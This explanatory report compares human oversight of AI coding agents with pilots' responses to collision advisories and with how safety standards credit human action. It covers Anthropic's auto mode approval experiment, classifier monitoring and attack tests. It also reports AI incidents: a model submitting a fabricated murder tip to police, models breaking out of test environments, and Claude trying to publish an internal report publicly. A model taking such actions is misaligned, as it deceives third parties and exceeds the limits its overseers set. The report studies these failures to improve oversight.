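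Spoken advisories and ICAO's rules cover most of these steps for pilots, who mainly have to fly the manoeuvre promptly and strongly enough. A person overseeing an AI has no comparable rule that settles in advance whether its output is right.

The six-step chain largely matches the conditions for effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues worked out after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They say that the right information must be available, overseers must detect it, interpret it correctly and be capable of intervening, and a suitable intervention must be feasible. The chain separates understanding from judgement because a reviewer can see exactly what a piece of code does and still be wrong about whether it is safe.

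Gaube and colleagues also count willingness as part of the ability to intervene. A reviewer may have formal permission to stop a product launch but expect that doing so would hurt their career. An argument based only on the permission leaves out whether the reviewer would be willing to use it.

Barrett and colleagues list details missing from DeepMind's safety case that affect several steps. The safety case doesn't describe the reviewers' roles, so readers can't tell which outputs reach them. It also doesn't say who can refuse approval or how long an intervention takes, so readers can't assess the last two steps. Anthropic's manual review requirement covers the first step for shared code, and its remark about visible tool use supports the second. Anthropic offers less evidence that the reviewers judge correctly.

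### Obeying an advisory and overseeing a model

| | Pilot who receives a resolution advisory | Person who oversees an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Follow it, with few exceptions | Accept good output and stop bad output |
| Frequency | About once per 7,000 flight hours | Often many times a day |
| What the person receives | A short spoken instruction | Anything from a score to thousands of lines of code |
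| Time to respond | Seconds | From seconds to weeks |
| Possibility of deliberate deception | None | Central to the scheming scenario |

An overseer who always accepts the AI's output has failed, even if nearly all of that output is good. If 1 in 100 changes proposed by a coding agent is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 99% of the time but prevents no harm. Rejecting every change would prevent all the harm but make the agent useless.

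Measuring the quality of oversight therefore requires at least two rates: the share of harmful outputs that the person stops, and the share of good outputs that the person stops by mistake. A compliance rate like those in the European radar study has no equivalent of the second rate, because it is based on the assumption that the crew should follow every advisory.

How often people have to act also affects what can go wrong. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive an advisory about once in ten years, so surprise and lack of practice can affect the response. Someone who approves dozens of changes a day still gets little practice at recognising a dangerous one if nearly all of them are harmless.

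The aviation evidence that most resembles oversight comes from pilots who saw the other aircraft and decided for themselves whether to obey the collision avoidance system. They compared the system's output with other evidence, and some were confident but wrong. Those who erred relied on the system too little, whereas automation bias leads people to rely on automated systems too much. We therefore can't assume that people who review AI will make errors of the same size or in the same direction.

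### Can people oversee general-purpose AI?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that having a human check the output is "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks that public services want to give to general-purpose AI. By general-purpose AI they mean systems built on large language models, which will attempt any task someone can describe in words. Their main example is British policing.

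Relins and Birks accept that oversight can work for narrow AI, which does one defined job. For example, a face-matching tool gives a score, and its developers can measure how often it is wrong. The officer using it decides whether the match makes sense given other information, such as where the suspect was at the time, and does not have to check the tool's calculations.

A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case they did not need the summary, or work it out, which repeats the task the model was supposed to save them. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can get the full productivity gain only by relaxing the oversight. Fluent writing makes checking harder, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that does not reflect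 how it reached its answer.

How far this argument applies depends on how long it takes to check an answer compared with producing one. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to summarise a file, including 45 minutes to read it. To check a model's summary for omissions, the officer must still read the file and spend another 5 minutes reading the summary, so the model saves only 10 minutes. Checking only that the file supports each statement in the summary would take 15 minutes, but it would not show what the model had left out.

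Checking takes much less work for some other tasks. A programmer can run tests on code in far less time than it took to write, and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical proof. Relins and Birks reply that AI-written code that passes automated tests is often still unfit for use. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it does not show that reviewing code takes as much work as writing it. Their argument is persuasive for summaries and other open-ended analysis, but much less so where people can check a result without redoing the work.

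Gaube and colleagues think people can oversee AI effectively under the right conditions, but they do not expect one reviewer to catch everything in real time. In their view, developers should also monitor how the system performs across many cases and retrain or redesign it when necessary, while compliance officers enforce legal and contractual requirements.

This avoids part of the dilemma. If a police force thoroughly checks 100 summaries and finds serious omissions in five, it learns something about the error rate without checking every summary. It can then restrict the tool or stop using it. But sampling does nothing for a person whose case depends on a faulty summary that nobody checked. Relins and Birks also warn that findings about a general-purpose model transfer poorly from one use to another, so a force would have to repeat the exercise for each new task.

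The Dagstuhl group has little evidence so far that its approach reduces harm. Its members applied their planning template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template helped them see that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But this exercise on paper tested whether the template was practical, not whether the resulting oversight worked. All four examples are defined tasks, closer to narrow AI than to the open-ended work that concerns Relins and Birks.

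Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before anyone deploys them. They also warn that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, that productivity targets can reward quick approval, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to check it. If an organisation ignores these problems, its overseers may provide only an illusion of control and take the blame when something goes wrong.

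Researchers disagree about what organisations should do before the evidence exists. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can assess it for particular tasks, whereas Gaube and colleagues offer a way to design and document oversight now. For a safety case, Relins and Birks's stricter demand is reasonable, because a developer that counts on reviewers to reduce risk should be able to show that they can do so for the task in question. Anthropic's own assessment suggests that how well reviewers can do this will vary within a single company. Anthropic expects monitoring to work fairly well when researchers can watch a model's actions, but less well when the model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, where a reviewer may have to repeat much of the reasoning to find a mistake.

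## How do people respond to AI advice, alerts and approval requests?

People who use coding agents may have to approve the agent's actions dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 the company announced that an automatic check called auto mode would make most of these decisions by default on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including its main experiment, in which people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Their error was accepting a bad proposal, whereas pilots in the radar studies mostly erred by not following good advice.

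### Approving a dangerous command

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Nothing dangerous ran, even when testers approved the command.

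Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Before actions run, a program called a classifier sorts them into safe and risky ones, checking for any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

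| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Evidently, some of the commands that auto mode misses are also hard for testers to recognize as dangerous. Adding a tester's check to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%, so treating the person as an independent second barrier in a safety argument would overstate the protection.

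With over a thousand testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The experiment's realism is more doubtful, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have thought that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete because Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the experiment. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. This suggests that auto mode does not block commands constantly, but it does not show how many of the blocks were correct.

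Anthropic found the same pattern in records of real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

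Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the safety systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily than in the other. The sessions do show that serious harm got past manual approval in real use, which the experiment could not show.

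### What an approval rate leaves out

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* attributes an earlier figure of 93% to Anthropic. Anthropic's explanation is approval fatigue, a term its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses for when people, after many prompts, no longer pay close attention to what they are approving.

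A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve prompts carelessly. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user might refuse that one and 29 others because they would rather do the task differently, while a careless user might approve the dangerous one and refuse 30 others. Both would approve 97% of the prompts. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

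The rise from 93% to 97% does not show that individual users became less careful. The two figures may cover different users, and people can create rules that stop certain prompts from appearing, which changes the mix of prompts that remain.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, 13 times the rate for single permission requests, so approving everything is not a fixed habit for them. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts and describe the work in ordinary language, and users know what they wanted. Most rejections presumably happen because users prefer another approach, so the 39% is evidence that users pay attention, but not that they are good at spotting danger.

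### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Samir Passi at the research institute Data & Society. Their argument has these steps:

1. Nobody can test everything an agent might do in advance, so someone has to judge its actions while it works.
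2. That job falls to the user, who is also trying to get their own work done.
3. The agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than the user can follow, so the user relies on quick rules of thumb.
4. Long use of automation weakens the skills and the knowledge of the situation that the user would need in order to step in. Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983.
5. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could be reinforced in later models.

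Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that users cannot keep up. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, so the later figure may include more of them. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous commands.

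Even taken at face value, the fall explains little of the failure, because testers who had only just started approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If breaks or shorter sessions had kept testers as alert as they were at the beginning, they would still have approved most of these commands. The reasons they approved commands at the start matter more. They may not have read the prompts or recognised the danger, or they may have trusted the surrounding software.

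The claim about lasting loss of skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, and studies that link heavy use of AI to poorer critical thinking. However, writing an essay is very different from reviewing a command. They also cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. These latter studies show that people checked poorly, but they don't show that the same people had checked better before.

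Researchers could test the claim by comparing how many planted errors people catch before and after months of working with agents. A decline within one session looks more like tiredness or habit, which rest might cure. Lost skill would require regular practice without the agent. To address both problems, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers teach people to recognise fatigue, rotate them through the job and preserve their expertise, and that developers build in deliberate pauses and displays that help users regain an overview.

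The effect on training is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as potential. If developers trained a model on approvals that people gave without reading the requests, the model could learn that harmful actions are acceptable, though developers could also filter such data.

Anthropic largely agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that users approve actions without examining them, but their recommendations differ. Anthropic moved most of the decisions to a classifier, while Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat overseers' needs as at least as important as the agent's abilities. For a single, plainly dangerous command, the evidence favours the classifier by a wide margin, and better support for users would have to raise the 17% a great deal to compete.

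The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

Bainbridge's irony could also arise in auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then takes over after the classifier has flagged several actions as risky, possibly hours after they last looked at the task. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover" and note that the person must know enough about the situation to take control safely. The participants in Anthropic's experiment had seen every earlier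 prompt, so the results don't show how well someone would judge the first prompt after a long absence.

### Switching the questions off

Users can also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about command-line commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

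Many of these rules allow far more than they appear to. About 43% of the users had a rule that permits any command to a language interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data to another computer, so the rule has nearly the same effect as allowing everything, though the person who wrote it may think they approved only one tool.

The 97% approval rate leaves out every action covered by such a rule and every session without prompts. A developer who counted only the recorded approvals would therefore overestimate the share of an agent's actions that people had reviewed.

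Turning the prompts off can be a reasonable choice for one user, much as ignoring a nuisance alert can be for a pilot. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, each takes 10 seconds to read, and the user would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The user would then spend about 200 hours reading prompts for each dangerous command they caught. That time is well spent if the command would have destroyed a company's database, but not if it would have overwritten a temporary file. The user also bears only part of the harm when an agent damages a system that other people depend on.

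Dismissed alerts need to be interpreted as carefully as approved requests, because a dismissal may be correct. Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans for a radiologist. Suppose it flags 100 scans, ten of which show real bleeding. A radiologist who dismisses 90 flags may have kept the right ten, or may have dismissed five real bleeds and accepted five false ones. The override rate is 90% in both cases, but in the second case five patients with bleeding go undiagnosed.

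Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is synergy, meaning that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but judging those rejections by this standard requires knowing how many of the rejected plans were sound.

### A false tip to the police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The sighting never happened. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

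The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

| Date | Days after the tip | Event |
|---|---|---|
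| 18 July | 0 | The police system marks the tip as spam, and it never reaches homicide investigators |
| 30 July | 12 | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its models, after searching records of cybersecurity tests |
| By 31 August | 44 | Automatic monitors have checked recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from their enclosed environments |
| 9 September | 53 | Anthropic reports a search of about 481 million transcripts |
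| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic discovers the tip |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | 83 | Anthropic publishes its report |

The people who designed the task had the earliest chance to prevent this, either by banning form submissions or by using a simulated website. Instead, the instructions left the model to decide whether a false police tip counted as "destructive". A reviewer who compared the action with the written rules might not have reached a clearer answer.

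The Philadelphia police could have noticed next, but their spam filter removed the tip before investigators saw it, so no one there was misled by it or asked where it came from. Officials did not explain why the filter marked it as spam. An investigator who had read the tip would have had no obvious reason to suspect an AI.

At Anthropic, anyone who read the transcript could have seen the problem at once, since a language model cannot have seen a person in a Philadelphia street. Relins and Birks's objection, that checking an AI's analysis can take as long as doing it, does not apply here because this check was easy. But for ten weeks the transcript apparently reached nobody who checked it.

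Anthropic was searching for something else that summer. The July search covered cybersecurity tests, so it probably excluded a model browsing ordinary webpages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitors used to detect models breaking out of enclosed test environments. These monitors were used before models were released, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was already public and had not broken out of anything to reach the police website.

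The September search was much wider. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it included training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

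A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 80 working years to read 9.2 million. People could see only the few that software passed on to them, so what they noticed depended on what the software was searching for. It was searching for break-ins, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the false tip and similar actions as significantly less severe than break-ins. If the tip was among the 9.2 million transcripts, the software could have left it out without malfunctioning.

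The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's fake murder tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell them. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, and that the White House now requires disclosure. Such a rule can shorten the nine-day reporting delay but not the 72 days before discovery, because a company can't disclose something it hasn't found.

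Anthropic says the cases of this kind it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, that was in large part because of the spam filter. Without it, investigators could have spent part of those 81 days looking for a witness who did not exist.

### When people did catch something

The July search for break-ins used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of them. According to Anthropic, staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A scan of the set revealed a fourth break-in, from January.

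That success came seven months after the event, so it is not evidence of fast detection. But the staff had the specific job of assembling records for outsiders to examine, which gave them a reason to notice that some were missing. Gaube and colleagues make assignment part of their definition of oversight. In their view, someone has to deliberately give particular people the role and train them for it.

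The rejected plans fit this explanation. So does a case from inside Anthropic, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and prompted the user to decide about that specific action, which the classifier had already flagged. Without the classifier, the same request could have come after dozens of others that afternoon.

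Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its results only if people pay more attention to rare, important decisions than the testers paid to their prompts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the two. Researchers could test it by planting a harmful step in a plan, or by measuring how often people refuse dangerous commands when they see only the few commands that a classifier has flagged.

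Reviewing an agent's plan would also be an incomplete check, because a user could read the plan carefully and then approve each action without looking. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

### Which failures do pilots share?

| | Pilots | People who oversee AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mistake | Not following a correct advisory | Approving a harmful action |
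| What most alerts or requests concern | Aircraft that would have passed safely | Routine, harmless commands |
| Safeguard switched off or limited | TCAS II out of operation on 1.4% of flights, and set to traffic advisories only on 0.6% | 25% of Claude Code sessions start without permission checks |
| Effect of repetition | Little chance to observe it, with one advisory in about ten years of flying | Refusals of dangerous commands fall from 17% to 5% within a session |
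| Harm without any alert | Possible if the other aircraft's transponder is off | The false tip, which Anthropic discovered after 72 days |

Pilots who doubt valid advisories and software users who approve harmful commands make opposite mistakes, but both could be relying on what they have learned to expect. Most advisories come when the aircraft are in no danger, and most commands are harmless, so doubting an advisory or approving a command is usually right. Both responses fail in the rare cases that the safeguards exist for.

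Time pressure explains less of the failure with agents than in the cockpit. A pilot has seconds to act while the aircraft converge, whereas an agent normally does nothing until the user answers its permission prompt. Yet most testers approved the dangerous command, even at the start of a session. Giving reviewers more time will help only if they use it to read the request.

Pilots also switch off their safeguard far less often than programmers do. Radar data can show that a crew is flying with TCAS II in the wrong mode, whereas a programmer working alone can disable approval prompts with one setting. Anthropic lets organisations lock this setting centrally, so employers can keep the prompts on, but that does not make anyone read them.

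The standard pilot model, in which the response is timed from when the advisory sounds, has no close equivalent to the false tip. In Philadelphia, no alert reached anyone at Anthropic, so a model of the response that started with an alert would have left out the first 72 days.

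## How much credit do other safety arguments give to a human response?

Engineers were limiting the credit they could claim for a human response long before people began approving coding agents' commands, and the limits vary widely. Airspace planners may not claim any credit for a pilot following a resolution advisory. A chemical plant may claim that an operator's response to an alarm makes an accident ten times less likely. American guidance from 1988 let aircraft manufacturers treat a pilot's corrective action as certain if the failure was easy to recognise and the workload was not excessive.

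### Air traffic control: no credit at all

ICAO's rule is still in force. EUROCONTROL writes in the 2025 edition of its guide that controllers give the same service to aircraft with and without ACAS, and that preventing collisions "must exclude consideration of aircraft capabilities dependent on ACAS equipment". ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003) requires, in turn, that collision avoidance be fully capable of working when separation fails.

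Carpenter explains how planners should apply this to a proposed change in procedures. They first decide whether the change is safe without ACAS. If it is, they check whether ACAS would still reduce the risk of collision in the new traffic. If it would not, they should make the change anyway and stop operating ACAS there, because it would be irrational to give up a safe improvement to keep a fallback that should not be needed.

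ICAO reports that technical experts considered giving ACAS extra information to reduce nuisance alerts, but concluded that the information might be wrong, and that separation and collision avoidance could then fail together. Some of the advisories that lead crews to doubt the system therefore occur because the two layers are kept independent. Even so, the layers are not fully independent, since both use the altitude that each aircraft's transponder sends.

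Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk*, attacked a related European policy. Under it, air traffic management had to meet its target level of safety without help from safety nets, such as the alert that warns controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. Brooker called the policy irrational and argued that a risk assessment should include the collisions that safety nets prevent. An invented example shows how leaving them out can distort a decision. Suppose the target is at most 10 collisions in some long period:

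| | Collisions without safety nets | Risk ratio of the safety nets | Collisions with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Plan B | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The policy accepts Plan A and rejects Plan B, although Plan B would kill fewer people.

The case for the policy is that the last column depends on how people respond, and planners know little about that. EUROCONTROL puts the risk ratio of the TCAS II software at 4.9%, while Chabert and Arino estimated 21.5% for the whole European system, which includes slow crews and unequipped aircraft. A planner who relied on the smaller figure when the larger one was true would allow more than four times as many collisions as intended. Planners under pressure to fit in more traffic would also be tempted to use up any margin the safety net provided.

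EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) replaced the policy that Brooker criticised. It gives another reason for caution, risk compensation, the idea that people who feel better protected may take less care without noticing. The support for this comes from general theory and fields such as road safety, not from measurements of controllers.

The 2010 policy allows a ground-based safety net to count as part of a combination of safeguards, but never as the only one. The organisation that runs the net must explain what happens when it fails and show that it does not rely on the net too heavily. The organisation may also include the net's effect when it works out how safe its traffic has been. That answers part of Brooker's objection, because the records can now reflect the real risk even though designers may not rely on the net. However, the document is not entirely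 consistent, because its explanatory notes also say that safety nets should not be a means of mitigation. The policy still gives ACAS no credit.

### Process plants: a factor of ten

An alarm in a refinery may tell an operator to close a valve because a tank is nearly full. IEC 61511 (2016), the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, limits the claimed risk reduction to a factor of 10 for a protective layer that works through the ordinary control system, such as this kind of alarm together with the operator's response. Engineers must therefore assume that the alarm and response together fail at least one time in ten.

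Suppose the level control on a tank fails once in ten years, and the company wants no more than one overflow in 10,000 years. The alarm and the operator bring the rate down to once in 100 years. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from something else, such as an automatic shut-off valve, however good the operator is.

Even the factor of 10 has conditions. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, uses it for a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal and at least 10 minutes to act. EEMUA 191, the alarm guide of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, allows a stronger claim if the alarm system is separate from the control system, the alarm is obvious and stays in view, and the operator has trained for that particular failure. It advises against claiming a failure rate below one in 100 for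 any operator action, even a very simple one with several alarms.

Two British accidents show why the conditions matter. At the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck. The operators' alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded as petrol overflowed. An independent switch that should have stopped the filling also failed. With no alarm to prompt them, the operators' response should have received no credit in that scenario, however alert they were. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, the alarms worked, but two operators received 275 of them in the 11 minutes before an explosion, roughly one every two seconds.

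By this standard, pilots' responses would get little credit. In the European radar study, 23% of crews had not responded to a Climb or Descend advisory after 8 seconds, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about four. Pilots also have only seconds to respond, rather than the minutes the chemical industry asks for.

### Nuclear plants: waiting before counting on anyone

Germany's nuclear standard KTA 3501 generally requires the protection system to manage the first 30 minutes of an accident without manual action. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 calculates a minimum time by adding the time operators need to diagnose the event to the time they need to carry out the action. If the total is longer than the plant can wait, the designer has to automate the action.

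A safety argument that sets a minimum time before counting on operators' help still has to consider the harm they could do before then. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling within about five minutes because a misleading water level suggested that the reactor's cooling system was overfilling.

For actions that may count, analysts estimate the probability of error through human reliability analysis. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman and colleagues, 2005), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published, works as follows:

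1. Start with one failure in 100 for diagnosing a problem and one in 1,000 for carrying out an action.
2. Multiply by factors for eight conditions, including the available time, stress, training and the quality of the displays. High stress doubles the chance of a wrong diagnosis and a highly complex situation multiplies it by five, so together they raise it from one in 100 to one in ten.
3. Add the probabilities for diagnosis and action.
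4. Correct the result if the same people have already failed at an earlier task.

Time has a very large effect in these methods. In their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), Swain and Guttmann estimated that a control room team facing one abnormal event has a 10% chance of still not having diagnosed it after 10 minutes, 1% after 20 and 0.1% after 30. They based these estimates mainly on expert judgement and gave an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in each direction.

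The same handbook contains the usual correction for dependence. If N is the chance that a task fails on its own, the chance that it fails after an earlier task has failed is (1 + 19N)/20 with low dependence, (1 + 6N)/7 with moderate dependence and (1 + N)/2 with high dependence. Suppose two people check the same valve, and each would miss a fault one time in 100:

| Dependence | Second person misses it after the first has | Both miss it |
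|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 51% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

With moderate dependence, the second check reduces the misses by a factor of less than seven, rather than 100. The formulas express a judgement about how strongly two failures go together, and the analyst has to choose the level of dependence. They would also apply to two flight crews. If each crew ignores one advisory in ten, and the first has ignored its advisory, the chance that the second does too is 23% with moderate dependence and 55% with high dependence.

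Multiplying many small probabilities can still produce an implausibly low total. Later guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not be set below about one in 100,000. Researchers who compared predictions with the performance of 14 crews in a simulator at Halden, Norway, found that analysts could reach quite different estimates for the same task, even with the same method. So although a calculated error probability is more transparent than a flat cap, it is not necessarily more accurate.

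### Cars: the driver's response becomes a design requirement

Under ISO 26262 (2018), the functional safety standard for road vehicles, car makers use a driver's assumed response to decide how reliable the electronics must be. They rarely subtract that response from a calculated risk. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and for controllability, the chance that the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm. Together, these ratings set a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding.

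Take a fault that could cause fatal injuries in an everyday driving situation:

| People who could avoid the harm | Controllability | Safety level | Target for random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | C1 | B | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | C | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| Fewer than 90% | C3 | D | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours |

Raising the estimate from 89% of drivers to 91% relaxes the hardware target tenfold, along with the standard's requirements for software development and testing. A car maker therefore has a financial reason to rate drivers' abilities highly.

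The standard accepts driver tests as evidence for a C2 rating. If 20 drivers face the fault and all of them cope, we can be 95% confident that at least about 86% of such drivers would cope, slightly below the 90% that C2 requires. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers without a failure. Showing the 99% required for C1 would take 299, so engineers usually have to justify that rating by judgement. The standard assumes that the driver is licensed, law-abiding and not tired, and in that respect its driver resembles the standard pilot.

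### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification similarly bases design requirements on an assumed human response. American rules allow a failure with "major" effects about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. If a manufacturer assumes that pilots will deal with a failure, it may be classed as major instead of catastrophic, which allows the equipment that causes it to be far less reliable.

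Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings activated it repeatedly, and 346 people died.

Boeing had rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major hazard. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement, pull against it, trim the aircraft back and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to switch off the stabiliser's motor. Federal guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond in four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee's investigation (2020). MCAS could move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, and the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The committee's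 investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined why the assumption failed. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the sensor fault that would make MCAS move it. In flight, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. On the two accident flights and an earlier Lion Air flight with the same fault, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

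The earlier Lion Air crew eventually switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, so the response was possible. But for the safety assessment to hold, pilots in general had to be able to do this promptly and with every alert sounding. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about pilots.

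Boeing did not test pilots' responses with the alerts that a real sensor fault would set off, even though general guidance on human error was already available. FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), published four years before the agency certified the MAX, advised designers to minimise design-related errors and help crews detect and manage the rest.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews to prioritise. Congress later exempted the remaining MAX versions on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. In the 2020 law, Congress also instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA revised its general rule on system safety in August 2024, and its *System Design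 and Analysis* (2024) carries out the instruction on documentation. This document replaced the 1988 guidance that had let manufacturers treat a pilot's response as certain.

The new circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule and is not binding. Writing down an assumed response time lets a regulator challenge it, but someone still has to test it with suitable pilots. Manufacturers recognise this gap. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the proposals that followed the MAX accidents and made 15 recommendations, with separate topics for assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots.

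For the MAX, the FAA relied less on pilots. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once per event, and its limits leave pilots enough control to overcome it. The agency also required simulator training.

### Which numbers come from data?

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| No credit for ACAS in airspace planning | Policy, whatever the compliance rate |
| Risk reduction of 10 for an alarm response | Convention, in round powers of ten |
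| 30 minutes without operator action | Convention |
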